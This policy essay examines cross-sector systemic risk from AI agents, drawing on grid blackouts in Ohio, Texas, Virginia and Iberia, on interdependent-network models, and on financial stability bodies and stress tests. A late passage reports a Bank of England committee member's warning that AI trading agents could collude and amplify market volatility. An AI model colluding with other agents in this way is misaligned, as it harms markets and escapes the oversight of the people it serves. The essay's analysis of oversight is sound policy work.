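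Agents built on language models usually take seconds to reach a decision, while high-frequency programs take microseconds. The slower pace may give a person time to step in, but the gilt crisis suggests that slow decisions can also lead to a crisis. Trustees, fund managers and bank lenders produced the spiral of forced sales over several days, mostly by telephone and email. If AI agents had managed the schemes' cash, they might have sent money to the LDI funds within minutes and prevented those sales. They might equally have raised the money by selling the schemes' company bonds all at once, and moved the crisis to another market.

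## What regulators could see in power failures that crossed sectors

A power failure disrupts services in other industries, whereas trouble in a financial market mostly moves money from one firm to another. Water pumps stop, trains halt between stations, and mobile phone masts stop working once their batteries run down. Governments usually investigate these failures at length and publish the results, so we can tell fairly well what each industry's regulator could see while the damage was spreading into other industries.

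### Four kinds of dependence

In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001), Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguished four ways in which infrastructures depend on one another. A dependence is physical when one system needs something that another produces, as a gas-fired power station needs gas. It is cyber when a system needs information sent over a network, such as the readings that a grid control room gets from its substations. It is geographic when one local event can damage both systems, as when a flood reaches a power cable and a telephone line in the same tunnel. Any other dependence is logical, and most of these work through prices, rules or people's decisions.

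One of their examples was Galaxy 4, a communications satellite whose failure in 1998 cut off most American pagers, including those of many doctors. Hospitals had a cyber dependence on the satellite that most of them probably didn't know about. Another example was California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, in which the dependence was largely logical. State rules limited what utilities could charge households while the wholesale price rose sharply, so the utilities ran out of money to buy power.

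The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University observed that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber dependences and pay some attention to geographic ones. The neglect of logical dependences matters for AI agents. On the night of the late wind, the lorries were plugged into a working grid, and only the price stopped them from charging. A map of every cable and data link in the country would not have shown that connection. Agents will probably add many more like it, since they often affect one another by changing prices, bookings and queues.

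### The failed alarm in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some Americans waited two days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Water pumps lost power, and officials in Cleveland and Detroit told residents to boil their water.

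The trouble began around Cleveland, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. According to the task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working soon after 2:14 p.m., and nothing on the screens showed it. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and protective equipment switched them off. The operators saw no alarms and assumed that all was well. When a neighbouring power company phoned about a line that had briefly switched off, the operators had seen no sign of it. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that a server had failed, and they restarted it, but they didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

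Two regional coordinators were supposed to have the wider view. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for FirstEnergy's area, and PJM, which coordinates a large part of the eastern grid, was responsible for the neighbouring company. MISO had software that used many measurements to estimate the condition of its whole grid. The results were unusable that day because the software had the wrong status for one line. An engineer corrected the error but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. After someone turned them on again, the software failed because MISO didn't know that another line, outside its area, had been lost. PJM could see strain on lines near the border but not what was causing it. The coordinators also had no effective procedure for dealing with a problem that one noticed in the other's area.

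FirstEnergy could probably have prevented the wider blackout by cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron shortly before 4:05, but its operators didn't know they needed to. Another line then failed, and the collapse reached New York and Ontario within minutes, too quickly for anyone to organise a response.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed four groups of causes for the 2003 blackout: poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition that day, untrimmed trees, and poor diagnostic support from the coordinators. Three of the four concern what people knew. On paper, a regional coordinator already had the wide view that a cross-sector body would need. It lost that view because its software had the wrong status for one line, and an analyst who fixed the error went to lunch without turning the software's automatic runs back on. A company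 that relies on alarms to supervise its agents runs the same risk, because if the monitoring software stops, the screen looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong.

### The loop between gas and electricity in Texas

During a week of severe cold in February 2021, Texas had an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity, equal to nearly half of that winter's peak demand, out of action for more than two days. The figure comes from FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, oversees the reliability of the US grid, and NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces the reliability standards. Grid operators in Texas and nearby states cut off more than 23,000 MW of demand, the largest deliberate cut in American history, and more than 200 people died in Texas.

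Gas wells and processing plants froze, so gas-fired power stations ran short of fuel. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered utilities to cut customers off, because a grid can collapse completely if supply falls too far short of demand. Some of those customers were gas producers, whose pumps and compressors ran on electricity. Their output fell, so the power stations had even less fuel.

Utilities keep lists of customers, such as hospitals, to spare during a power cut, but most gas facilities were not on them. Some gas sites had joined a scheme that paid customers to switch off when power was short. The scheme made sense to the electricity industry, which wanted less demand in an emergency, and to the gas companies, which earned a little money from it.

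This loop made the shortage worse when ERCOT had no reserves left, and the Texas grid came within minutes of total collapse. But it was not the main cause of the blackout. FERC and NERC attributed about 44% of the failures at power stations to frozen equipment and 31% to fuel problems. Loss of electricity, from deliberate cuts or fallen lines, caused roughly a fifth of the lost gas production.

In Texas the Public Utility Commission regulates electricity, while the Railroad Commission, despite its name, regulates oil and gas. The electricity regulator could find out which power stations lacked fuel but had no authority over the wells. The gas regulator had little reason to study the utilities' lists of protected customers. Federal officials had the same problem on a larger scale, because FERC can approve binding reliability standards for power stations but not for gas wells.

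The loop was foreseeable. The 2021 freeze was the fourth cold spell in ten years to endanger the grid, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). The one in February 2011 had also shut down both power stations and gas facilities. After a six-month inquiry into that freeze, FERC and NERC recommended that power stations prepare for winter and that utilities review which gas facilities to protect from power cuts. Owners were largely free to ignore this advice. In 2021, 81% of the power-station failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures the stations were supposedly designed to withstand.

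The Texas legislature then put the electricity regulator, the gas regulator, ERCOT and the state's emergency managers on one committee and told it to map the connections between gas supply and power stations. The map included more than 65,000 facilities by the spring of 2022. A cross-sector body would need a similar map for AI agents, but that map would go out of date much faster than a map of pipelines.

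Binding federal standards for cold weather began to apply to power stations in 2023, twelve years after the inquiry into the first freeze. Federal law still has no equivalent for gas production. After another storm cut gas supplies to power stations in the eastern United States in December 2022, FERC and NERC asked Congress and the states to set standards for gas production too.

### A model of two networks that need each other

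A loop like the one in Texas can do more damage than either industry would expect from studying only itself. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) showed this with a simple model, using power and communication networks as its example. Each power station depends on one particular computer for control, and that computer depends on the station for electricity. Random links join the stations to one another, and other random links join the computers. A station or computer works only while it is connected to the main group in its own network.

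If some of the power stations fail, their computers stop. This cuts other computers off from the main group, so they stop too, which shuts down more power stations. The process repeats until nothing else fails.

Let p be the share of each network that survives the original damage, P the share still working at the end, and k the average number of links. If both networks have the same k,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

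The term e^(−kP) is the chance that none of a station's links leads to the working group, so 1 − e^(−kP) is the chance that at least one does. The station needs such a link in its own network and its computer needs one in the other, so the equation squares this chance. The equation for a single network has no square, because the station needs a link only in its own network. With an average of four links, the solutions are as follows.

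| Share removed at the start | Single network: share still working | Linked pair: share still working |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and holds together until it has lost 75% of its members. The pair still seems to work after losing 38% but has collapsed at 39%. If members have k links on average, a single network needs more than 1/k of them to survive the initial damage, and the pair needs more than 2.4554/k. *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (2010) extends the equation to more networks by replacing the square with a higher power. With four links on average, three dependent networks collapse once they lose about 23% of their members, and four collapse at about 12%.

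Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, members with a great many links, help a single network survive random damage but make a pair of linked networks more fragile. The pair is more fragile because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected member of the other. For example, a data centre that serves half a country could depend on a minor substation.

Suppose each network had its own regulator, which tested that network alone. Both regulators could correctly report that their network would survive the loss of 70% of its members, but the two networks together would collapse after little more than half that damage.

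### What the model leaves out

When a line in a power grid fails, its power immediately takes other routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away rather than next to it. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this matters by simulating failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test network, using both the pattern of links and a model of how power flows.

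The share of connections lost was a poor predictor of the size of the blackout. The correlation between the two was about 0.48 across all the simulations in the 40 areas, and only 0.21 for random failures. Many failures that broke fewer than a tenth of the connections caused very large blackouts. Removing the ten substations that carried the most power blacked out 72% of demand on average, while removing the ten that carried the least blacked out 5%. A regulator with only a map of the connections would therefore have trouble deciding which substations to protect.

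Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, questioned the conclusion that linking networks makes them fragile. They took a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 substations, added a communication network of similar shape, and disabled substations at random. In a version that tracked only links, as Buldyrev and colleagues had done, every extra connection between the two networks made a collapse more likely. In more realistic versions, the control centre used the communication network to find overloaded lines and reduce the strain on them. Extra connections then made the grid safer, even if the computers could lose power during the blackout. They increased the risk only where losing a computer immediately shut down the supply and demand at its substation, a design that engineers try to avoid.

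*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) offers a compromise between the two views. In its model, a moderate number of connections makes the largest cascades less likely but small ones more frequent.

These results fit the two American blackouts fairly well. In Ohio, the companies and coordinators needed more information from one another, so better connections would have helped. In Texas, some gas compressors stopped as soon as they lost electricity, which resembles the one design that Korkali and colleagues found harmful. Backup generators would have removed much of the danger without cutting any connection. Separating AI agents into groups, the safeguard that Nagaraj and Lee analysed, calls for the same caution because it could also block the messages an operator needs to stop a failure. A map of dependencies should therefore record what passes along each connection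 and what happens when it breaks.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

The computer industry and the grid now depend on each other in a way grid operators didn't anticipate. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia, in an area with many data centres. Engineers had set the line's controls to switch it back on up to three times from each end, in case the fault had cleared. It hadn't, so the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for less than a tenth of a second each time. The grid's protective equipment worked correctly throughout.

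Other engineers had set many of the data centres to count these voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute make a data centre switch to its own batteries and generators, where it stays until someone reconnects it by hand. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that the grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of demand in total, about 1,260 MW of it at the third dip. Operators had long planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not for the loss of so many customers. When supply exceeds demand, a grid's frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment. This time the rise was small and the operators corrected it.

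It is sensible to switch a line back on when a fault may be brief, and to disconnect computers from an unreliable supply, but the combination caused trouble. Nobody had compared the utility's settings with those of the data centres. The data centres also had no reason to report a problem, since their backup systems had worked as intended. As Power Magazine points out, the effects on the grid don't appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log.

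According to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and published a paper on their risks in July 2025. It then issued recommendations to the industry, and in January 2026 it announced a review of cryptocurrency mines that had reduced their demand in a similar way (NERC, 2026). But NERC's standards bind only registered companies, and data centres were not registered. NERC's 2025 review of the Virginia event had listed whether to register large loads as a question to resolve.

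The question was still open on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure put another line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing nearly 3,000 MW switched to backup power. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres to disconnect. Demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, its largest such loss ever, though PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. One event caused the first group to disconnect together, and their disconnection caused the second group's, so this was a correlated failure followed by a cascading one.

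Six days earlier, FERC had ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centres and similar loads, and to submit the first phase by 31 December 2026. That phase will not specify how large a disturbance a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid. PJM expects those requirements in 2027, three years after the first event. This is a better record than the gas industry's, because investigators learned from a near miss and published their findings before anyone lost power. But the rules have not kept up with the danger, since the 2026 loss was two and a half times as large as the one that prompted the work.

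### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, and with it many trains, traffic lights, phones and card payments. The operators restored supply in about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. It was the first European blackout in which excessive voltage set off the cascade.

Voltage on a grid, which is a little like pressure in a pipe, tends to rise when lines carry little power. Some power stations and special equipment can lower it by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. Around noon, the power flows across the grid began to swing back and forth. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by switching in more lines and reducing the flow between the two countries, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

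ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, explains why the Spanish grid could not bring the voltage back down. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have. Operators had to connect the special equipment by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was in use at 12:32.

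At 12:32:57, generators began disconnecting to prevent damage from the high voltage. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. Three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds, and four seconds later the lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. The grid's emergency system then cut off customers automatically. Engineers had designed that system for power shortages, the usual kind of blackout, and it was of no use in this one. When voltage is already too high, cutting demand can raise it further.

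The grid had passed all its coordination calculations that morning, as Digital Substation also reports, and the incident rules gave little warning either. According to the panel's final report, part of which appears in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), Spanish voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the rules counted a violation only after 30 seconds. The report also says that none of the earlier swings in power counted as an incident. Household solar panels disconnected too, which the investigators learned from a company that makes the equipment connecting those panels to the grid.

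There had been warnings in a looser sense. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that the grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that high voltage had often disconnected generators and customers. On the morning of the blackout, operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, and so many actions can make it hard to keep track of a grid's condition. Two large power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and had an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator. But ENTSO-E's panel also found weak voltage control, and it blamed some generators too because their protective settings didn't meet the requirements.

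Spain allowed the voltage on its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, while Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts. Spain's higher limit left its generators little margin before they disconnected. The CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, confirmed the 435-kilovolt limit to the investigators. Because a regulator's own rules can contribute to a failure, the body that reviews the failure needs enough independence to question them.

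### What grid practice offers

Grid operators can tell whether supply matches demand from a single number, the frequency, because all the generators on a connected grid turn in step. No comparable measure would reveal that thousands of AI agents were about to buy the same thing. Monitoring agents is more like monitoring voltage, which differs from place to place, so someone has to combine many measurements to see the whole grid. Managing voltage is the part of grid practice that went wrong in Spain.

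The regional coordinator may be the most useful thing to copy. In North America, coordinators receive live data from the companies in their area and can order them to act, for instance by cutting demand. Europe's Regional Coordination Centres mostly calculate and advise, while national operators keep control. The centres must also investigate the most serious incidents, and their findings on the Iberian blackout went into the final report, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. A coordinator for AI agents, like those in North America, would need data that companies must supply and some means of making them respond. Deciding whose data it should receive would be far harder than for a power grid, because an agent's area of operation has no geographic border.

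The American grid had no binding standards until after the 2003 blackout. According to Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*, the task force recommended replacing voluntary rules with enforceable ones and funding NERC in a way that made it independent of the companies it oversaw. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007. But the law didn't cover gas wells or data centres, and the later failures came through those. Standards for AI agents could go out of date in the same way if they applied only to a fixed list of companies.

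Europe has the better arrangement for investigations. After a blackout as severe as the Iberian one, the law requires an expert panel, and operators from unaffected countries lead it. The Iberian panel had 49 members, including regulators from 12 countries, and two engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led it. Its job was to explain the failure, not to assign blame.

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) says that even this panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish power companies and local networks, which delayed its work. The companies had reason to be careful. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the CNMC was preparing its first penalties in December 2026, 19 months after the blackout, and had opened its most serious proceedings against the grid operator's parent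 company and Iberdrola, among others. A company that expects a fine will have its lawyers read every file before it hands anything over, even to investigators who don't assign blame. People investigating AI agents would need a legal right to the logs, and probably a rule against using what companies hand over to punish them.

Rehearsals may be the easiest part of grid practice to copy, though grid operators don't always do enough of them. In October 2026 the CNMC warned that Spain's procedure for restarting the grid had never been fully tested, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. NERC runs a large exercise every two years in which power companies practise for attacks on the grid alongside government agencies and other industries. If someone at such an exercise before July 2024 had asked a data-centre engineer what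 three voltage dips in a minute would do, the engineer could have answered immediately.

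## Do bodies that watch for systemic risk see trouble and act on it?

Somebody has to organise an exercise like that and think of inviting the data-centre engineer. In finance, governments gave this kind of job to new bodies after the 2008 crisis. The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, the European Systemic Risk Board started work in 2011, and Britain's Financial Policy Committee got its legal powers in 2013. All three watch for risks across banks, insurers, funds and markets. None has authority over energy or transport, but their record is the best evidence available on how a cross-sector body for AI agents might perform.

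| | US Council | European board | British committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | The Treasury secretary (chair), the heads of eight federal agencies and an independent insurance expert | The leaders of the European Central Bank, 27 national central bank governors, a European Commissioner, the heads of three EU supervisory authorities, and the heads of its advisory committees | Six Bank of England officials, the head of the FCA and five outside experts |
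| Who attends without a vote | Two federal officials and three state regulators | Mainly national supervisors | A Treasury official |
| Data it can demand | Its research office can require reports from financial companies and subpoena them | Mostly totals, from other authorities; figures on single firms only after a reasoned request | None directly; the PRA and FCA collect data from firms, and the PRA can also ask some funds and suppliers |
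| Warn | Yes, chiefly in a yearly report to Congress | Yes, in public or in confidence | Yes, chiefly in a report twice a year |
| Recommend | Yes; a financial regulator must comply or explain within 90 days | Yes; EU bodies, governments and authorities must act or explain | Yes, to anyone; it can require the PRA and FCA to comply or explain |
| Direct | Can place a company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision | No | Can order the PRA and FCA to use certain tools, such as limits on banks' borrowing |

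Nine of the Council's ten voters run an agency or department that the Council might need to criticise. The tenth is the insurance expert, whose name is not among the nine signatures on the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Three of the nine signatories were acting heads of their agencies. The British committee has more outsiders, but the Bank of England's list of members shows that half its voters work for the Bank.

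### Four designations, none of which lasted

The Council's strongest power is to designate a company whose distress could threaten the financial system, which puts it under the Federal Reserve's supervision. In July 2013 the Council designated the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital. It added two more insurers, Prudential Financial that September and MetLife in December 2014. By October 2018 all four had lost the designation.

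GE Capital's release was arguably a success. The company sold businesses, cutting its assets by more than half, and the Council released it in June 2016. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation because the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, as its own guidance required, and had refused to consider the cost to the company. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018, under a new president. The Council released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential a year later. AIG had shrunk a good deal since its rescue in 2008, but Prudential was larger than when the Council designated it.

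The Council may have been wrong about the insurers in the first place. The only voting member appointed for insurance expertise voted against designating Prudential and MetLife, arguing that the majority misunderstood the business. People can't usually cash in an insurance policy as quickly as they can empty a bank account. Sector regulators likewise object that general bodies misunderstand the sectors they oversee.

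The Council then changed its policy on designation twice. In 2019 it decided to address risky activities first, and to designate companies only after weighing the costs and benefits. It dropped those conditions in 2023. In December 2025 company determinations were on its agenda again, according to its minutes (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025). A company that expects the rules to change with the president has a good reason to resist designation and wait.

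### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic on 1 May. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money quickly.

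Officials had known about the underlying problems for months. On 6 March Martin Gruenberg, who headed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and had a vote on the Council, said in a speech that American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses. The FDIC had been publishing similar figures every quarter. Federal Reserve supervisors had also raised concerns with Silicon Valley Bank itself. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to a review that Barr led for the Federal Reserve.

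In April 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, similarly found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank but had not escalated their response in time.

The Council could have listed the banks that had both large bond losses and large uninsured deposits. Banks report both figures every quarter, and the heads of the agencies that collect the reports sat on the Council. Its annual report of December 2022 discussed rising interest rates in general terms, but the Council made no formal recommendation about such banks. Once the run had started, the agencies acted quickly, and by the evening of Sunday 12 March they had guaranteed every deposit at the first two banks.

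The members have since disagreed about the lesson. Barr's review concluded that supervisors had been too slow and not forceful enough, and that looser rules had contributed. In 2025 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, with different members, argued that supervisors' excessive focus on management and governance had distracted them and the banks from financial risks. This argument has some merit, since many of the complaints to Silicon Valley Bank did concern governance. But the Council was judging its own member agencies, and its conclusion matched the policy they were already pursuing.

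### Europe's general warning

On 22 September 2022 the European board adopted its first general warning. It warned that slowing growth and rising interest rates could hurt indebted households and companies, lower asset prices and weaken banks, possibly all at once. It called on banks and authorities to preserve or build up their reserves. The British government announced its tax cuts on 23 September. The Bank of England stepped in to calm the gilt market on 28 September, and the board published its warning the next day.

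The warning's effect is hard to judge, though its timing looks impressive. Some countries made their banks hold more capital over the following year, but several had already planned to. The EU then got through the collapse of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse without a banking crisis of its own, either because the warning helped or because the danger was smaller than the board feared. The warning was also broad enough to fit almost any bad outcome, and it didn't specifically identify the pension funds' borrowing against gilts as a risk. Many of those funds were legally based in Ireland and Luxembourg, whose central bank governors sit on the board.

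The board has had more effect when it named who should act. It warned eight countries about their housing markets in 2016 and sent six of them formal recommendations in 2019. Luxembourg, one of the six, introduced binding limits on mortgages in 2021.

### Why people ignore good warnings

Suppose a precaution costs £20 million a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of losing £2 billion. It is worth buying, because it prevents an average of £40 million a year in losses. But even without the precaution, there is a 90% chance that the loss would not happen during a minister's five years in office. A minister who pays for it will most likely spend £100 million without preventing any loss, and would have looked thrifty by refusing.

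Legislators do act when a danger has a known date. Before the year 2000, Congress let the regulator of American credit unions examine the technology companies that served them, because it feared that computers would misread the new date. That power expired in 2001, and the regulator still can't inspect suppliers that thousands of credit unions share. GAO asked Congress in 2015 to consider restoring the power, and repeated the request in a May 2025 report on AI in finance.

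The members of a council also have agencies to protect, and an agency head who votes to criticise a colleague can expect the same treatment later. In 2012 the chair of the SEC could not persuade enough fellow commissioners to tighten the rules on money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed a formal recommendation, which would have required the SEC to adopt the changes or explain why it had not. The SEC wrote its own rules in 2014, and the Council let its proposal lapse. The pressure probably helped, but the Council proposed such a recommendation only once in its first decade.

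GAO also found faults in the Council's design. In 2012 it asked the Council to state which agency should carry out each recommendation and by when. In 2016 it pointed out that the Council's powers did not match its mission. The Council can act against a single company but can only recommend action on a risk that many companies create together, which is the kind that matters most for AI agents. GAO suggested that Congress consider changing the law, but Congress has not done so.

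A new government can change what a body that monitors systemic risk looks for without changing the law. In a letter introducing the 2025 report, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, noted that the law creating the Council never defined "financial stability". He argued that it depends on economic growth and economic security, and that the Council should therefore also look for rules that burden the economy unduly. There is some reason to do this, since regulators seldom add up the cost of all their rules, but it leaves the Council less time to look for dangers.

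Britain has a milder version of the same pressure. The Financial Policy Committee must support the government's economic policy, subject to its main task of protecting stability. The Chancellor sends it recommendations, most recently described in the Bank of England's *Response from the Financial Policy Committee*. The committee proposed to relax one of its limits on banks' borrowing, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). The public record shows that some members worried this would encourage more borrowing in important markets, and that the committee agreed to study the point further.

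The committee got its best result by attaching a number to its warning. It wanted LDI funds to be able to survive a 2.5-point rise in yields. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes that the funds held up that month when war in the Middle East pushed up the yield on ten-year gilts by about 0.74 points. That shock was smaller than the one in 2022, and the number was adopted only after a near disaster.

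### What the three bodies have done about AI

Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the Council first named AI as a risk in December 2023, under Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen. Two years later, the AI chapter of its annual report was titled "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability". The chapter mentions misuse, cyber risk and the high share prices of AI companies, but not the chance that many agents will act alike. The Council also set up a working group to promote useful AI and monitor its risks. The group's remit is unusually wide for a financial body because it includes risks from AI outside financial services.

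The Council and the Treasury then held four round tables with industry. At one in April 2026, some participants wanted cross-sector groups to share data on AI-related cyber risks (U.S. Treasury, 2026). In May, participants asked regulators to start discussing who is liable when AI agents buy and sell (U.S. Treasury, 2026). The Treasury plans to use these conversations for recommendations on removing barriers to innovation. In July, the Council heard about the round tables and about a recent exercise in which several agencies rehearsed a geopolitical crisis (U.S. Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026). The government could run a similar exercise for AI agents.

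The European board has concentrated on cyberattacks. In July 2026 it called the most advanced models "a paradigm shift for cybersecurity" that for now favours attackers, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). It also worried that the leading AI companies are all outside the EU. A December 2025 report by its scientific advisers had gone further, listing the uniformity and speed of AI models among the features that could make a crisis worse.

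The Financial Policy Committee has looked hardest at agents. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), it set out how AI might threaten financial stability. In March 2026 it reviewed the evidence on each risk, assessing its size, its direction and whether the Bank had the data to track it. It found that firms were holding back from using advanced AI for important decisions mainly because they could not interpret or predict it well enough to trust it. That could change quickly as the technology improves. The committee also saw that it could not rely on firms' own caution, because a firm might profit from an agent that made fraud or sharp price swings more likely for everyone else.

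Individual members have been blunter. Breeden told the June forum that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In November Jonathan Hall, one of the committee's outside experts, warned that trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). That month the whole committee asked who pays when an agent's transaction goes wrong, according to Business Quarter.

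In June the committee warned that AI was finding software flaws so fast that the rush to repair them could cause errors and outages across connected services. Less than five months later, such repairs apparently caused the NSA's outage. The committee, a group of financial officials in London, had seen the danger because it threatened banks. It could tell British banks to prepare, but no one was responsible for warning every other industry that was repairing the same software.

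None of this work has yet produced a formal warning, recommendation or direction about how agents interact. That is defensible in finance, where firms have handed little over to agents. But the committee's judgement depends on what banks tell it, and it has no comparable information about hauliers or hospitals.

### How the Bank of England tested a whole system

Ordinary stress tests don't account for how firms' own reactions would affect prices. In June 2023 the Bank of England launched the system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise designed to include those reactions. About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses took part. The Bank published the results in November 2024 (Bank of England, 2024).

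The firms had to imagine ten working days of turmoil after a geopolitical shock. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, demand for company bonds fell even more, and a medium-sized hedge fund went bust. Each firm worked out day by day what it would lose and how it would respond. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to cover firms that had not taken part, and looked for plans that could not all succeed. It then discussed its findings with the firms and gave them a harsher version of the scenario that reflected their combined actions, so they could change their plans.

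The most useful finding was about repo, a form of short-term borrowing secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers listed extra repo as a way to raise cash in an emergency. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which none of the participating banks would have provided it. The banks had enough money, but they were worried about who might fail next. A supervisor who checked only a fund or only a bank would have found its plan sensible, and only someone who had both plans could see that they contradicted each other.

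Company bonds had a similar problem. Firms wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of the safer sterling bonds, but banks were willing to take only about £4 billion onto their books, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Some of the selling resulted from a change made after the 2022 crisis. LDI funds now keep large reserves, and in the exercise they asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to refill them immediately. The schemes raised much of it by selling other assets, including company bonds. Testing only the LDI funds would have correctly shown that they were safe, but not how refilling their reserves added to the selling of company bonds.

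The gilt market itself only just kept working. Sales used up 70% of the amount banks would buy before demanding a better price, and selling another £0.5 billion of long-term gilts would have used up the rest. In *The SWES*, a speech for the Bank, Foulger (2024) concluded that single-sector exercises cannot find weaknesses of this kind.

The exercise had three weaknesses. Firms reported what they thought they would do, and managers in an actual panic might be more cautious. The sample leaned towards large firms. The results also soon became outdated. The exercise was based on October 2023, when hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the gilt repo market, but a year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank of England estimated that if banks had then cut their lending to the funds by a tenth, the funds might have sold up to £5 billion more gilts, enough to more than double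 the sales in the exercise. The Bank is now running a second exercise, on private markets, and developing smaller versions that its own staff can run.

### A version for AI agents

The same method would suit AI agents in several sectors, and predicting behavior would be easier. A fund manager has to guess how colleagues would behave in a panic, whereas a company could run its agent in a copy of its normal working environment and record what it did.

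The organisers might start with a shared forecast that is wrong for six hours, or a cloud provider that slows down. They would present the same event to agents acting for energy suppliers, trading firms, hauliers, hospitals and banks. After each round they would calculate the combined effect of the agents' actions on prices, electricity demand and queues for computing, and report it back to them. They would repeat this until the actions settled or something failed. The Bank took months to run two rounds, but agents could complete dozens in a day.

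Suppose ten lorry depots each have an agent that moves charging to two in the morning when daytime power is expensive. Each depot needs 10 MW, and the local network has 60 MW to spare. Each depot's plan would pass a test on its own, with 50 MW left over, but all ten together would exceed the spare capacity by 40 MW. As in the repo problem, the firms would all be counting on the same reserve.

Choosing which companies to invite would be the hard part, because a sample of large companies would miss small but important ones. The organisers could start by asking the providers of shared forecasts and cloud services which industries they serve. The results would go out of date whenever a company changed its model or its instructions, so a small exercise every few months would be more useful than a large one every few years. Companies would want to keep their agents' limits secret from competitors.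 The Bank dealt with a similar worry by removing the scale from one of its charts.

The Bank also had the support of the financial regulators and the Pensions Regulator, and firms are used to answering the Bank's questions. If the energy regulator invited a hospital to such an exercise, the hospital could decline.

### Investigating after the event

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes in the United States, as well as accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines, so it already works across industries that have different regulators. It has about 400 staff. It can subpoena evidence but can't make rules or impose fines, and nobody can use its conclusions about an accident's cause in a lawsuit for damages. Airlines and manufacturers help its investigators establish the facts, but may not send lawyers to do it. The transport department has to answer its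 recommendations within 90 days.

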